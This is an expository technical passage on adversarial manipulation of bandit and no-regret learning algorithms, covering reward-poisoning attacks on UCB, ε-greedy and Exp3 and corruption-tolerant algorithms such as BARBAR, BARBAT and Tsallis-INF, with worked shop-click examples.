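An opponent that knows the learner's algorithm can plan against it. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller facing a buyer who bids using a learning algorithm. It cites data from Bing's advertising auctions, where most advertisers' bids were consistent with low regret.

The attack works on mean-based algorithms. Such an algorithm plays an arm with probability at most γ if the arm's total reward so far is more than γT below another's, where γ goes to zero as T grows. Common versions of Exp3 are mean-based.

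Suppose the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. The buyer runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each value, and pays nothing and doesn't get the item when it bids 0. Over 120,000 rounds, the best fixed price earns the seller 30,000. The seller instead gives the item away whenever the buyer bids 1 in the first half of the rounds, then charges 1 for the same bid in the second half.

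| Value to the buyer | Gain per free item | Loss per item at price 1 | Stops bidding 1 | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | after round 80,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | never | 15,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | never | 15,000 |

The seller earns 40,000. When the item is worth 0.5, the buyer keeps overpaying because the earlier free items still give a bid of 1 a good average payoff. With more bid levels, the seller can take almost all of the item's value to the buyer, which is 60,000 here. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to auctions with several buyers. A buyer who refuses to bid above the item's value is only partly protected, since the seller can still earn 35,000 by lowering the minimum price over time.

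Low policy regret does not protect the buyer here. The seller can fix the whole plan before the first round, so policy regret equals ordinary regret, and both are low. When the buyer's value is 0.5, always bidding 1 and never bidding both leave the buyer with nothing, as does the algorithm. The buyer would have done better to stop bidding halfway through, but both kinds of regret compare the algorithm only with playing a single arm throughout.

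Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out what an opponent can gain in other games. They compared this with the Stackelberg value V, the most the opponent could earn per round by publicly committing to a random mix of moves and letting the learner choose its best reply. Under mild assumptions, an opponent can earn almost V per round against any learner with sublinear regret. The opponent slightly alters the mix so that the learner has only one best reply, and the learner soon has to settle on that reply.

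Sometimes the opponent can do much better. In this version of their example, each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's.

| Opponent's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the opponent plays Top for 50,000 rounds and then Bottom for 50,000. The learner always plays the arm with the highest total so far. At the halfway point, Left has a total of 500, Right has 0 and Mid has −50,000. Left falls behind Right after 500 rounds of Bottom, and Mid takes the whole second half to catch up, so the learner plays Right for the last 49,500 rounds. The opponent earns 99,000, even though V is 0.

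The learner ends with 0, as it would have by always playing Mid or always Right, so its regret is zero. But if it had played Mid instead of Right every time, it would have earned 49,500. Swap regret measures this kind of loss by comparing the learner with the best rule for replacing each arm, wherever the learner played it, with another arm.

Low swap regret removes the opponent's advantage. If the learner has low swap regret, Right must be close to the best reply to the opponent's mix of moves in the rounds when the learner plays Right. The opponent could have publicly committed to that mix, so it earns little more than V per round. The same argument applies to the learner's other arms. Standard methods can turn an algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low swap regret. Braverman and colleagues use a similar idea for auctions. When the item is worth 0.5, their modified buyer also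 compares its results with what it would have earned by bidding as it does when the item is worth less. The seller can then do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the opponent's best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that this can be computationally hard, using a reduction from Independent Set, a well-known hard graph problem. This hardness offers learners little protection, because a plan as simple as changing moves once, halfway through the game, can be very profitable for the opponent.

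### When ordinary regret is the right measure

If the learner's actions don't affect later losses, as with an investor too small to move the market, ordinary regret is the right measure, and guarding against reactions makes the regret bound much larger. With two arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,700 for Exp3 and 26,700 for its mini-batched version.

Ordinary regret is also enough in constant-sum games, where whatever one player gains the other loses, even if the opponent reacts. Suppose some random mix of arms guarantees the learner an average reward of v per round. Then, whatever moves the opponent made, some fixed arm would have averaged at least v per round against them. With two arms and 100,000 rounds, Exp3's expected total is at most 527 below that arm's, so its expected average is at least v − 0.0053 per round, even if the opponent knows the algorithm and plans every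 move around it.

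## How little tampering does it take to steer a learner?

An adversary that falsifies observations can cause the standard algorithms for random rewards to suffer linear regret, with tampering that grows only like log T. It makes good arms look bad until the learner stops playing them, and the learner then collects almost no data that could correct the mistake. Most of these results assume strong corruption, in which the adversary sees the learner's choice before it tampers.

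### Discarding the best arm early

Suppose again that 60% of visitors would click on the kettle and 50% on the lamp, and that the shop runs arm elimination for a million visitors. An adversary erases every click on the kettle from the first round. The kettle's average is then 0 and the lamp's is about 0.5, so their intervals separate when the margin √(2 log T/n) falls below 0.25. This takes n = 32 log T (about 440) displays of each product. The adversary can stop after erasing about 265 clicks, because the algorithm has by then dropped the kettle for good, and the shop loses about 100,000 clicks as a result.

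The damage lasts only because the learner stops displaying the kettle. If the learner had continued, about 2,200 genuine displays would have raised the kettle's average back above the lamp's.

UCB never drops an arm permanently, but it can go a very long time without choosing one. Most work on these attacks uses a version whose margin in round t is 3σ√(log t/n), where σ measures the noise and is 0.5 for clicks. While an arm goes unchosen, its score rises only as fast as √(log t), so the wait grows exponentially with the number of false records. If the lamp's average is 0.5 and the kettle's record shows 100 displays without a click, UCB returns to the kettle around round 67,000, or around round 1.1 million if the record shows 125 such displays.

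Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, prove a general version of this calculation. They also tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings. Their adversary can add fake ratings but cannot alter genuine ones. For each film except the least popular, it waits until UCB has shown the film about 345 times, then adds enough zero ratings to push the film's average below that of the least popular one. Over a million rounds, UCB chose the least popular film 99.68% of the time, compared with 0.02% when the adversary added the same number of fake ratings at random times.

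### Lowering every arm but one

The adversary can also tamper lightly throughout. Suppose it subtracts 0.2 from the observed reward whenever the learner shows the kettle. Erasing a random third of the kettle's clicks has the same effect on average. The observed means are now 0.4 for the kettle and 0.5 for the lamp, so the learner prefers the lamp. If it still shows the kettle 1,000 times in 1,000,000 rounds, the tampering totals 200, while the learner forgoes 0.1 in each of the other 999,000 rounds, for a total of 99,900.

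Raising the lamp's reward by 0.2 would create the same observed gap, but the adversary would have to tamper in all 999,000 rounds when the learner shows the lamp, for a total change of 199,800. It couldn't stop early, because after 10,000 inflated displays, another 10,000 genuine ones would bring the lamp's average back down to 0.6. Lowering the other arms takes little tampering because the learner then rarely chooses them, while an adversary that raises the target has to tamper in most rounds.

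The subtraction must be large enough to make the kettle look worse than the target. If the adversary took only 0.08 from the kettle, the kettle would still look better, at 0.52. The learner would keep showing it, and the adversary would subtract nearly 80,000 in total with almost no effect. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that against a learner with logarithmic regret, a constant subtraction works only if it exceeds the largest gap between the target and any other arm.

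Their main result covers an adversary that doesn't know the arms' mean rewards. The adversary tracks the average of each arm's genuine rewards. Each time the learner plays an arm other than the target, the adversary subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that arm's observed average below the target's by a safety margin. The attack works on UCB and on ε-greedy, an algorithm that usually plays the arm with the highest average but picks an arm at random with a small probability, here of order 1/t in round t. Under attack, the share of rounds in which either algorithm plays another arm shrinks toward zero, and the total tampering over T rounds is of order log T.

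Jun and colleagues simulated two arms whose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the arms' mean rewards differed by 0.1, tampering made ε-greedy choose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 rounds without tampering. Tampering made UCB choose the worse arm in all but 2 of ten million rounds, while without tampering it chose that arm in only 156. Most of the tampering with UCB came near the beginning, and the total grew slowly after that.

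The adversary doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Shroff (2019) use an adversary that estimates each arm's lead over the target, adds a margin of error for both arms, and subtracts the total from that arm's reward. With high probability, this steers any learner that has logarithmic regret, and the total change to the rewards is again of order log T. In their simulations, this attack used slightly more tampering than the attack designed for ε-greedy and much more than the one designed for UCB.

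### Why lower regret makes a learner cheaper to steer

The same argument applies to any learner with a regret guarantee. Let R be its regret bound over T rounds on honest, random rewards. The adversary subtracts A from every arm other than the target, where A exceeds the largest gap Δ. What the learner sees is exactly what it would see in an honest problem in which the target is best by at least A − Δ. Each play of another arm adds at least A − Δ to its regret in that problem, so it can make at most R/(A − Δ) such plays. Therefore

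total tampering ≤ A × R/(A − Δ).

With A = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1, the adversary needs at most 2R of tampering. The table applies this bound to the kettle and the lamp over a million rounds, assuming the learner's regret on the observed rewards equals R.

| Regret on the observed rewards | Displays of the kettle | Total tampering | Clicks forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 99,900 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 99,000 |
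| 10,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 |

A learner that settles quickly on the best arm can be tricked just as quickly into settling on a worse one. A slower learner forces the adversary to tamper more, but it also loses more reward when nobody is tampering. Over a million visitors, showing every product to at least 1% of them would force the adversary to falsify 10,000 displays of the kettle. Without tampering, a shop with one inferior product, whose click rate is 0.1 below the best, would lose 1,000 clicks under the same policy, and this loss grows linearly with the number of visitors.

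Under weak corruption, the same attack would cost 200,000 whatever the learner's regret, which leaves room for algorithms that tolerate tampering.

### How far the cost can fall

Tampering more in each round can reduce the total amount of tampering. By a rough calculation, if the adversary subtracts 0.2 each time the version of UCB above shows the kettle, UCB shows it about 2,800 times in a million rounds, and the total is about 560. If the adversary erases every click instead, UCB shows the kettle only about 120 times, and the total is about 73.

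Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, analyse the attack that replaces every reward from the non-target arms with 0. The attack needs no estimates and steers any learner with logarithmic regret, using expected tampering of order log T over T rounds, provided the target arm's mean is above 0. They also prove that no attack on UCB can succeed with tampering of a lower order when rewards lie between 0 and 1. For large enough t, UCB has played every arm at least log(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it has seen, which means at least 13 plays in a million rounds. If the tampering grows more slowly than log T, its effect on an arm's average therefore shrinks towards zero, and UCB's regret stays sublinear.

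If rewards are unbounded, the adversary can succeed with even less tampering. It can wait until UCB first tries the kettle and then report a reward so low that the margin cannot make up for it within T rounds. For T = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.5, that margin is 3σ√(log T), or about 5.6, so a single false reward of about −6 would be enough, with a little allowance for noise. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives a strategy that works even if the adversary doesn't know T. With the number of arms and their gaps fixed, the total tampering it needs is of order σ√(log T), up to log log factors, and a lower bound shows that no adversary can succeed with much less.

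ε-greedy is harder to steer in this respect. It tries each arm about log T times at random, however bad the arm looks, and the adversary has to offset the genuine rewards from all those plays. Zuo's lower bound for ε-greedy is of order Δ log T.

### Algorithms built for adversarial rewards

Exp3's regret guarantee applies only to the losses it observes, so an adversary who alters those losses can exploit it. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) studies an adversary that raises the observed loss of every arm but the target to 1. If the target's own loss never exceeds 1 − ρ, each play of another arm adds at least ρ to the observed regret. A learner with regret of order T^α can therefore make only order T^α/ρ such plays, and the adversary changes the loss by at most 1 on each. For fixed ρ, the total change is of order T^α, with α = 1/2 for Exp3.

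The adversary has a harder task if the target always has a loss of 1. Raising the other arms' losses to 1 would only produce a tie, so the adversary must also lower the target's loss by some amount g. It does this in almost every round, which adds up to a change of about gT. The learner still plays the other arms up to order T^α/g times, and each time the adversary must raise the loss by up to 1. These two totals balance when g = T^((α−1)/2), which gives an overall change of order T^((1+α)/2). For Exp3 and a million rounds, g is about 0.03. Ignoring constants, the overall change is about 1,000 in the easy case and 32,000 in the hard one.

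Ma and Zhou tested both cases with two arms and a million rounds, averaging over ten runs. The other arm always had a loss of 0.

| Target's loss | Target chosen without tampering | Target chosen with tampering | Total tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 14,500 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 92.4% | 114,000 |

They also tested ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 that tolerates a stated amount of tampering. When set to tolerate T^0.9, or about 250,000, it still chose the target in 63% of rounds in the easy case. However, ExpRb greatly increased the amount of tampering the adversary needed, to 368,000.

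For some learners with regret of order T^α, an adversary that doesn't know the algorithm needs a total amount of tampering of at least order T^α. This matches the amount in the easy case, but Ma and Zhou leave open whether less would suffice in the hard case.

A regret guarantee may also be the wrong protection. If two products are equally popular, the seller of one can make the shop show it almost every time. This causes no regret, since the shop loses nothing, but the other seller loses nearly all its displays. Ma and Zhou point out that an algorithm can therefore keep regret low under tampering without preventing this harm.

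### When the target is already at the bottom

Bounded rewards can also make UCB hard to manipulate. If the lamp never gets a click, records of the kettle can't make it look worse than the lamp. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) works out the attack that needs the least tampering when the adversary can only add fake records before the learner starts.

The adversary adds fake clicks for the lamp to keep its average at some small level ρ until the end. Genuine failures dilute these clicks over T rounds, so the adversary needs about ρT fake clicks. It also adds enough fake failures for the kettle to keep the kettle's score below ρ, which takes about 9σ² log T/ρ² records. For a million rounds and σ = 0.5, the total number of fake records is smallest when ρ is about 0.04. The adversary then adds about 39,600 fake clicks for the lamp and 19,800 fake failures for the kettle.

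In the smallest successful attack, two thirds of the fake records promote the target, whereas the usual advice is to lower the other arms' rewards. With K arms, the total is of order T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3), which the paper proves is optimal, including the leading constant. If the target's mean is well above the minimum, order K log T fake records are enough. If the lamp's mean is 0.5, for example, about 125 fake failures for the kettle would be enough for a million rounds.

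### Avoiding detection

An adversary may also have to keep its tampering hidden. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the learner a test for tampering. After every play of an arm, the learner calculates an interval around the arm's average reward that should contain the true mean. If the arm's intervals have no point in common, its rewards probably didn't all come from one distribution, and the learner raises an alarm. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the learner chooses.

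In simulations, this test usually caught the attack of Jun and colleagues, which can push an arm's average down sharply after some honest rewards. A more careful adversary subtracts a fixed amount from an arm's very first reward onwards, so that the record stays consistent. But it has nothing to compare the learner's first reward with, so it doesn't know how much to subtract from that one. With UCB or ε-greedy, an undetected attack is likely to fail if this first reward exceeds the target's mean by more than

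√(2σ² log(π²K/(3δ))).

For ten arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this threshold is about 0.36. Below it, the stealthy attack succeeds with high probability, with total tampering of order log T.

The test gives much less protection to a shop that records clicks. At σ = 0.5 the threshold is about 1.8, and no click can exceed another product's mean by that much. An adversary that roughly knows the gap could also erase each of the kettle's clicks with probability one third, starting in the first round. The record would then look exactly like that of an untampered product with a 40% click rate, so no test of the observed rewards alone could tell the two apart.

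### Checking some of the rewards

A learner that can check some rewards against a trusted source does much better. Rangi and colleagues analyse one that checks every reward while it compares the arms, until it has identified the best arm with probability at least 1 − 1/T. It then plays that arm for the rest of the run and ignores further observations, so later tampering has no effect. Its regret is of order log T however much the adversary tampers, and it needs order log T checks. They prove that no learner can achieve logarithmic regret against every adversary with substantially fewer checks.

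If the shop uses arm elimination to compare the kettle and the lamp, their confidence intervals typically separate after about 8 log T/Δ² displays of each, or 11,000. The shop then checks 22,000 of its million displays, and its pseudo-regret is about 1,100 clicks instead of nearly 100,000.

The number of checks the learner needs depends on the gap between the products, so a fixed allowance may run out before it can separate two similar ones. With at most B checks and unlimited tampering, the worst-case regret is at least of order T√(K/B). For two products (K = 2), a million rounds (T) and 10,000 checks (B), this is about 14,000 lost clicks, ignoring the constant factor.

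If the adversary has a budget C and must tamper before the draw, tampering adds regret of order min(C, T/√B) to the ordinary regret of another algorithm by Rangi and colleagues, ignoring factors in K and log T. With B = 10,000 checks in T = 1,000,000 rounds, T/√B is 10,000, so tampering beyond roughly that amount no longer raises the bound.

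## How can a learner tolerate tampering fixed before it acts?

A shop with no trusted source cannot check its rewards, but it can still limit the damage if the adversary must decide what to falsify before the shop draws a product. The aim is to keep regret close to log T when nobody tampers and have it rise steadily with the budget C, instead of jumping to order T after a few hundred erased clicks.

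### Wider margins for a known budget

Tampering that totals C can change the sum of an arm's N observed rewards by at most C, and so their average by at most C/N. If C is 100, tampering shifts an average over 10,000 displays by at most 0.01. Lykouris and colleagues therefore add C/N to the margin that arm elimination uses for each arm. With high probability, every arm's true mean then lies inside its interval, whatever the adversary did. The algorithm drops an arm only if its interval lies entirely below another arm's, so it cannot drop the best arm while the intervals contain the true means.

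The attack that erased the kettle's first 265 clicks now fails. After 440 displays without a click, the kettle's margin is 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85, so its interval still overlaps the lamp's. The kettle's average recovers as genuine clicks come in, and the algorithm drops the lamp after about 24,400 displays of each product. Across a million visitors, the shop loses about 2,400 clicks instead of 100,000.

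Wider margins delay the elimination of bad arms even when nobody tampers. If the shop sets them for C = 265, it needs about 20,300 honest displays of each product to drop the lamp, compared with 11,000 for ordinary margins. In general, the learner plays each bad arm on the order of C/Δ more times, losing reward of order C per arm and KC in total. The learner also has to know C, because if its guess is too low, the adversary can still make it eliminate the best arm.

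### A race between fast and slow layers

Lykouris and colleagues run two copies of arm elimination side by side to avoid losing reward to precautions against tampering that never happens. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The adversary commits before this draw, so each unit of tampering reaches the slow copy with probability 1/C, and the slow copy receives at most one unit on average. A martingale argument shows that it receives at most ln(1/δ) + 3 units (7.6 for δ = 1%) with probability 1 − δ. The slow copy therefore needs only slightly wider margins. Whenever it drops an arm, the fast copy must drop that arm too.

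If the learner doesn't know C, it runs about log₂ T copies, called layers, and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). For a million rounds, it runs about 20 layers. The table shows what some of these layers receive if C is 1,000.

| Layer | Share of rounds | Rounds in a million | Average tampering received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500,000 | 500 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 31,250 | 31 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 977 | 1 |
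| 15 | 1/32,768 | 31 | 0.03 |

Suppose the adversary tricks layer 1 into dropping the kettle. Layer 1 then shows only the lamp until a slower layer that received little tampering drops the lamp, which also removes it from all faster layers. Layer 1 now has no products left, so whenever the learner draws layer 1, it instead uses the fastest layer that still has a product, and shows the kettle.

Waiting for the slow layer is expensive. With the kettle and the lamp, a layer needs about 22,000 displays to tell them apart. If C is 32, the learner may have to wait for layer 5, which takes about 700,000 rounds and can cost 70,000 clicks, or 2,200 for each unit of tampering. If C is 1,000, layer 10 would need 23 million rounds. The bound on pseudo-regret reflects this by dividing C by the gaps:

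Σₐ (KC + log T) log(KT)/Δ(a), up to a constant.

The factor K appears because the slow layer rotates through all the arms, while the fast layers may play the same bad arm every time. For each arm, C can be replaced by the tampering with that arm or with the best arm, whichever is larger, because the proof only compares those two.

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the layered design to ranked lists in which a user clicks on the first attractive item. However, its protocol lets the attacker see the list before tampering, and the list may reveal which layer produced it. The argument that slow layers receive little tampering is therefore safer against attackers that commit to their tampering before seeing the list.

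### BARBAR: sampling by estimated gaps

Gupta and colleagues replaced the layers with a single algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse". It never eliminates an arm. It works in stages called epochs, and epoch m proceeds as follows:

1. Take each arm's estimated gap from the previous epoch. In the first epoch, every estimate is 1.
2. Make the epoch long enough for each arm to receive λ/gap² plays on average, where λ is of order log(K log T).
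3. In every round, draw an arm at random, in proportion to its planned number of plays.
4. Compute new averages from this epoch alone, and subtract each from a cautious estimate of the best arm's average. The result is the arm's new estimated gap, but never less than 2^(−m).

If the estimated gaps are 0.01 for the kettle, 0.1 for the lamp and 0.2 for a toaster, the learner shows the kettle in 98.8% of rounds, the lamp in 1% and the toaster in 0.25%.

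The average for a seldom-played arm rests on few observations, but the learner draws arms at random, so the adversary cannot target those observations. Suppose an epoch has 100,000 rounds, the learner shows the lamp in 1,000 of them, and the adversary falsifies the lamp's reward in 2,000. Because the adversary doesn't know when the learner will show the lamp, it falsifies only about 20 of the 1,000 rewards the learner observes, which shifts the lamp's average by at most 0.02. In general, tampering of C in an epoch of N rounds can shift any arm's average by about C/N, however rarely the learner plays that arm. The proof allows for twice that, plus ordinary sampling error.

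To make an arm with gap Δ look much better than it is, the adversary must therefore tamper by order ΔN. In the next epoch, the learner plays that arm at most order N times and loses order ΔN, the same order as the tampering. The damage also fades. Each later epoch reduces the influence of old tampering on the estimated gaps by a factor of 8, while the largest possible number of plays grows only by a factor of 4. The total loss from tampering is then of order C for each arm. An arm with a roughly correct estimate costs λ/Δ per epoch, and there are at most log₂ T epochs. With probability 1 − δ, the pseudo-regret is at most of order

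KC + Σₐ log T log(K log T/δ)/Δ(a).

The tampering now adds a term to the regret that is not divided by the gaps. When the gaps are about √(K/T), which is the hardest case without tampering, the regret stays of order √(KT), up to logarithms, for any amount of tampering C up to √(T/K). With ten products and a million visitors, this limit on C is about 316.

The constants are too large for a problem as small as the shop's. Gupta and colleagues set λ to 1,024 ln(8K log₂ T/δ), which is about 10,600 for two products, a million visitors and δ = 1%. The first three epochs take about 446,000 rounds, after which the lamp's gap of 0.1 is still too small to affect any of the estimates. BARBAR therefore shows the two products equally often for all million rounds and loses about 50,000 clicks.

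### BARBAT: fixed epoch lengths

The factor K in BARBAR's bound reflects regret that the algorithm can actually incur. Suppose one arm always pays 1 and the others pay 0, and the adversary makes the good arm pay 0 throughout one epoch of C rounds. All the estimated gaps fall to their minimum, so the algorithm schedules the maximum number of plays for every arm. The next epoch becomes K times as long as it would have been, and the learner plays each of the K − 1 bad arms on the order of C times.

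Gupta and colleagues could remove the factor only with extra information, and they left the general case open. A learner that knows C can use epochs of at least order C rounds and spend the additional rounds on the leading arm. If all the tampering comes at the start, restarting arm elimination from scratch at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is enough.

Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, solved this problem by fixing the epoch lengths in advance. In their algorithm, BARBAT, each epoch is between 4 and 4.7 times as long as the one before, whatever the rewards. The arm that looked best in the previous epoch receives all the plays left after the other arms have had their λ/gap² plays, which is the "Best Arm gets Trust" part of the algorithm's name. If all C rounds of an epoch are falsified, the next epoch has at most about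 4.7C rounds, so the regret it adds cannot exceed that.

Trusting the leader is risky, because a bad arm may be in the lead. Without tampering, this is likely only in the early epochs, before the averages are precise enough to reveal the gap. These epochs add a term of order K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, and the term does not grow with T. BARBAT also lowers the permitted failure probability from one epoch to the next, so it doesn't need to know T. Its expected pseudo-regret is of order

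C + Σₐ log T log(KT)/Δ(a),

plus that fixed term.

The version published at NeurIPS, *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, includes simulations. In one, ten cooperating learners faced the same bandit problem for 50,000 rounds, with 12 or 16 arms and a C of 2,000 or 5,000. Averaged over 50 runs, BARBAT had the lowest regret per learner in all four settings, and its regret rose least when C increased. But the learners running BARBAR worked alone, while those running BARBAT pooled their observations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fixed epoch lengths. Two other comparisons, with learners that see several arms' rewards at once, also favored BARBAT. None of the three comparisons used a plain bandit problem with a single learner.

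*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) extends this line of work to networks in which some learners may themselves send false information. Each learner's regret again has an additive term proportional to C.

### Tsallis-INF: one algorithm for random and adversarial rewards

Another approach starts from an algorithm for adversarial rewards and shows that it does better when the rewards are mostly random. Earlier attempts assumed that rewards were random, tested that assumption, and switched permanently to an adversarial algorithm if the test failed. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) showed that one algorithm can achieve the optimal pseudo-regret for both kinds of reward, which had been an open question since 2012.

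Their algorithm is the version of INF described earlier, with a learning rate that falls like 1/√t. In round t, it plays arm a with probability

pₜ(a) = t/(L̂(a) − c)²,

where L̂(a) is the arm's estimated total loss and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. A few steps of Newton's method find c. If rewards are random and an arm has gap Δ, its total loss is about Δt above the best arm's. Its probability is then roughly t/(Δt)² = 1/(Δ²t). Adding this up over T rounds gives about log T/Δ² plays, the same order as UCB.

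For a gap of 0.1, the probability is about 0.1% in round 100,000. With a learning rate of 1/√t, Exp3's exponential formula would give about one in fifty trillion, which is far too small for the learner to notice a mistake. Other powers in the INF formula can also match UCB's rate, but only if the learner tunes them using the gaps, which it doesn't know.

### The self-bounding argument

Let R be the pseudo-regret on the observed rewards. Up to smaller terms, the analysis gives

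R ≤ 2 Σₜ Σₐ √(pₜ(a)/t),

where a runs over all the arms except the best one. For adversarial rewards, the square roots of K probabilities add up to at most √K and the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T, so R is at most 4√(KT).

If the rewards are random before tampering, R also has a lower bound. The clean pseudo-regret is S = Σₜ Σₐ Δ(a)pₜ(a), and R and S differ by at most 2C, so R ≥ S − 2C. Because this lower bound grows in proportion to the probabilities of the bad arms, while the upper bound grows only with their square roots, both can hold only if the probabilities are small.

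To turn this into a number, write R as (1 + u)R − uR for some u between 0 and 1, then apply the upper bound to (1 + u)R and the lower bound to uR:

R ≤ Σₜ Σₐ [2(1 + u)√(pₜ(a)/t) − uΔ(a)pₜ(a)] + 2uC.

Whatever the probability, each bracket is at most (1 + u)²/(uΔ(a)t), and hence at most 4/(uΔ(a)t). Summing over the rounds gives

R ≤ B/u + 2uC, where B is about 4 log T Σₐ 1/Δ(a).

Setting u = 1 gives B + 2C. If 2C is larger than B, u = √(B/(2C)) is better and gives 2√(2BC), so the regret on the observed rewards grows only like √C.

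This proof works only if there is a single best arm. Hu and Chen report that later work by Jin and colleagues removed this condition, and *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) tightened the bounds.

Zimmert and Seldin also ran simulations. With random rewards and means near one half, Tsallis-INF did much better than UCB and Exp3, and slightly worse than Thompson sampling, which plays each arm with the probability that it is the best. They then moved the means of all the arms together, keeping the gaps fixed. UCB and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret in some of these problems, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic.

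### Why one bound has C and another has √C

BARBAT's bound contains C because it measures regret on clean rewards, while the √C bound for Tsallis-INF measures regret on observed rewards. Converting from observed to clean regret adds up to 2C, which for large C far exceeds the square-root term. The table applies Zimmert and Seldin's bounds, with all their constants, to the kettle and the lamp over a million rounds.

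| C | Bound on observed regret | Bound on clean regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 750 |
| 100 | 950 | 1,150 |
| 1,000 | 2,400 | 4,400 |
| 10,000 | 5,660 | 25,660 |

In the last row, the bound for adversarial rewards, 4√(KT), replaces the √C bound because it is smaller. The right-hand column is relevant for click fraud.

The table below compares the designs on clean rewards, with ten products, a million visitors and a gap of 0.1 for each of the nine inferior products. It omits constants and terms that do not grow with T or C. The wider margins are set for C = 1,000 in both columns. No learner can lose more than 100,000 in this problem, so any bound above that is uninformative.

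| Design | Must know C? | Order of clean pseudo-regret | No tampering | C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider margins | yes | Σ (C + log T/Δ) | 10,200 | 10,200 |
| Layered race | no | Σ (KC + log T) log T/Δ | 17,200 | no guarantee |
| BARBAR | no | KC + Σ log² T/Δ | 17,200 | 27,200 |
| BARBAT | no | C + Σ log² T/Δ | 17,200 | 18,200 |
| Tsallis-INF | no | C + Σ log T/Δ | 1,200 | 2,200 |

Tsallis-INF has the best rate here, but its guarantee holds only on average over runs, whereas the guarantees for the layered race and BARBAR hold with high probability. Zimmert and Seldin cite a 2016 result by Auer and Chiang that an algorithm with the optimal pseudo-regret for random rewards cannot also have the optimal high-probability bound for adversarial ones. Hu and Chen prefer BARBAT because it needs no numerical optimization and several learners can easily share the work.

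### Why the loss must grow with C

When loss is measured on clean rewards, no learner can avoid a loss proportional to C, even if it knows C. In the earlier example of randomly swapped rewards, the learner can only guess, and its loss is about equal to the total amount of tampering. An adversary with a smaller budget can swap rewards in the same way for the first 2C rounds and then stop.

Exp3's average regret on observed rewards is of order √T whatever C is, but Exp3 does not achieve logarithmic regret on honest data. Lykouris and colleagues prove that a learner with pseudo-regret of order log T/Δ on honest data must, for some budgets C, have observed regret of order C with a probability that does not shrink as T grows.

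Such a learner can play an arm that looks worse only on the order of log T/Δ² times, so it must go through long stretches in which it hardly tries that arm. The adversary tampers before such a stretch and then stops. For example, it might erase a third of the kettle's clicks in the first 250,000 of a million rounds, which uses a budget of about 50,000. The kettle then appears to earn clicks from 40% of visitors and the lamp from 50%. If the learner spreads log T/Δ² displays of the kettle evenly over the doublings of the round number, it shows the kettle only about 140 times in the last 750,000 rounds.

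In those rounds the kettle's observed click rate is back to 60%, but the learner can discover this only from the 140 displays. There is a fixed chance, small in this example, that they look no better than before. If so, the learner stays with the lamp and ends with about 500,000 clicks, while the kettle's observed total is 550,000. The learner's observed regret is about 50,000, as large as C. This is compatible with the √C bound for Tsallis-INF because that bound is on pseudo-regret, which is an average, so runs with negative regret can offset runs like this one.

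### Private draws and second chances

The layered race, BARBAR, BARBAT and Tsallis-INF all depend on random draws that the adversary cannot foresee. An adversary that knew when layer 10 would run could falsify all of that layer's roughly 977 rounds with a budget of 1,000. In the BARBAR example, an adversary that could foresee the lamp's 1,000 displays could falsify all of them with half its budget, instead of about 20. Wider margins work without any randomness, but the learner has to know C.

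These algorithms also keep trying arms that look bad. In the layered race, the slow layers keep showing products that the fast ones have dropped. Every epoch of BARBAR or BARBAT plans at least λ plays of every arm, because no estimated gap is larger than 1, and Tsallis-INF tries an arm with gap Δ about once every Δ²t rounds. These plays lose little reward when the arm really is bad. If it only looks bad because of tampering, they eventually reveal its true rewards, unless the adversary keeps falsifying them. To make the kettle look 0.1 worse than the lamp for a million rounds, the adversary would need at least about 100,000 units of corruption, or one for every click the shop loses. It can keep the total that low by falsifying both products in the same rounds, because C counts only the larger of the two changes.

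## What changes when the adversary tampers after seeing the action?

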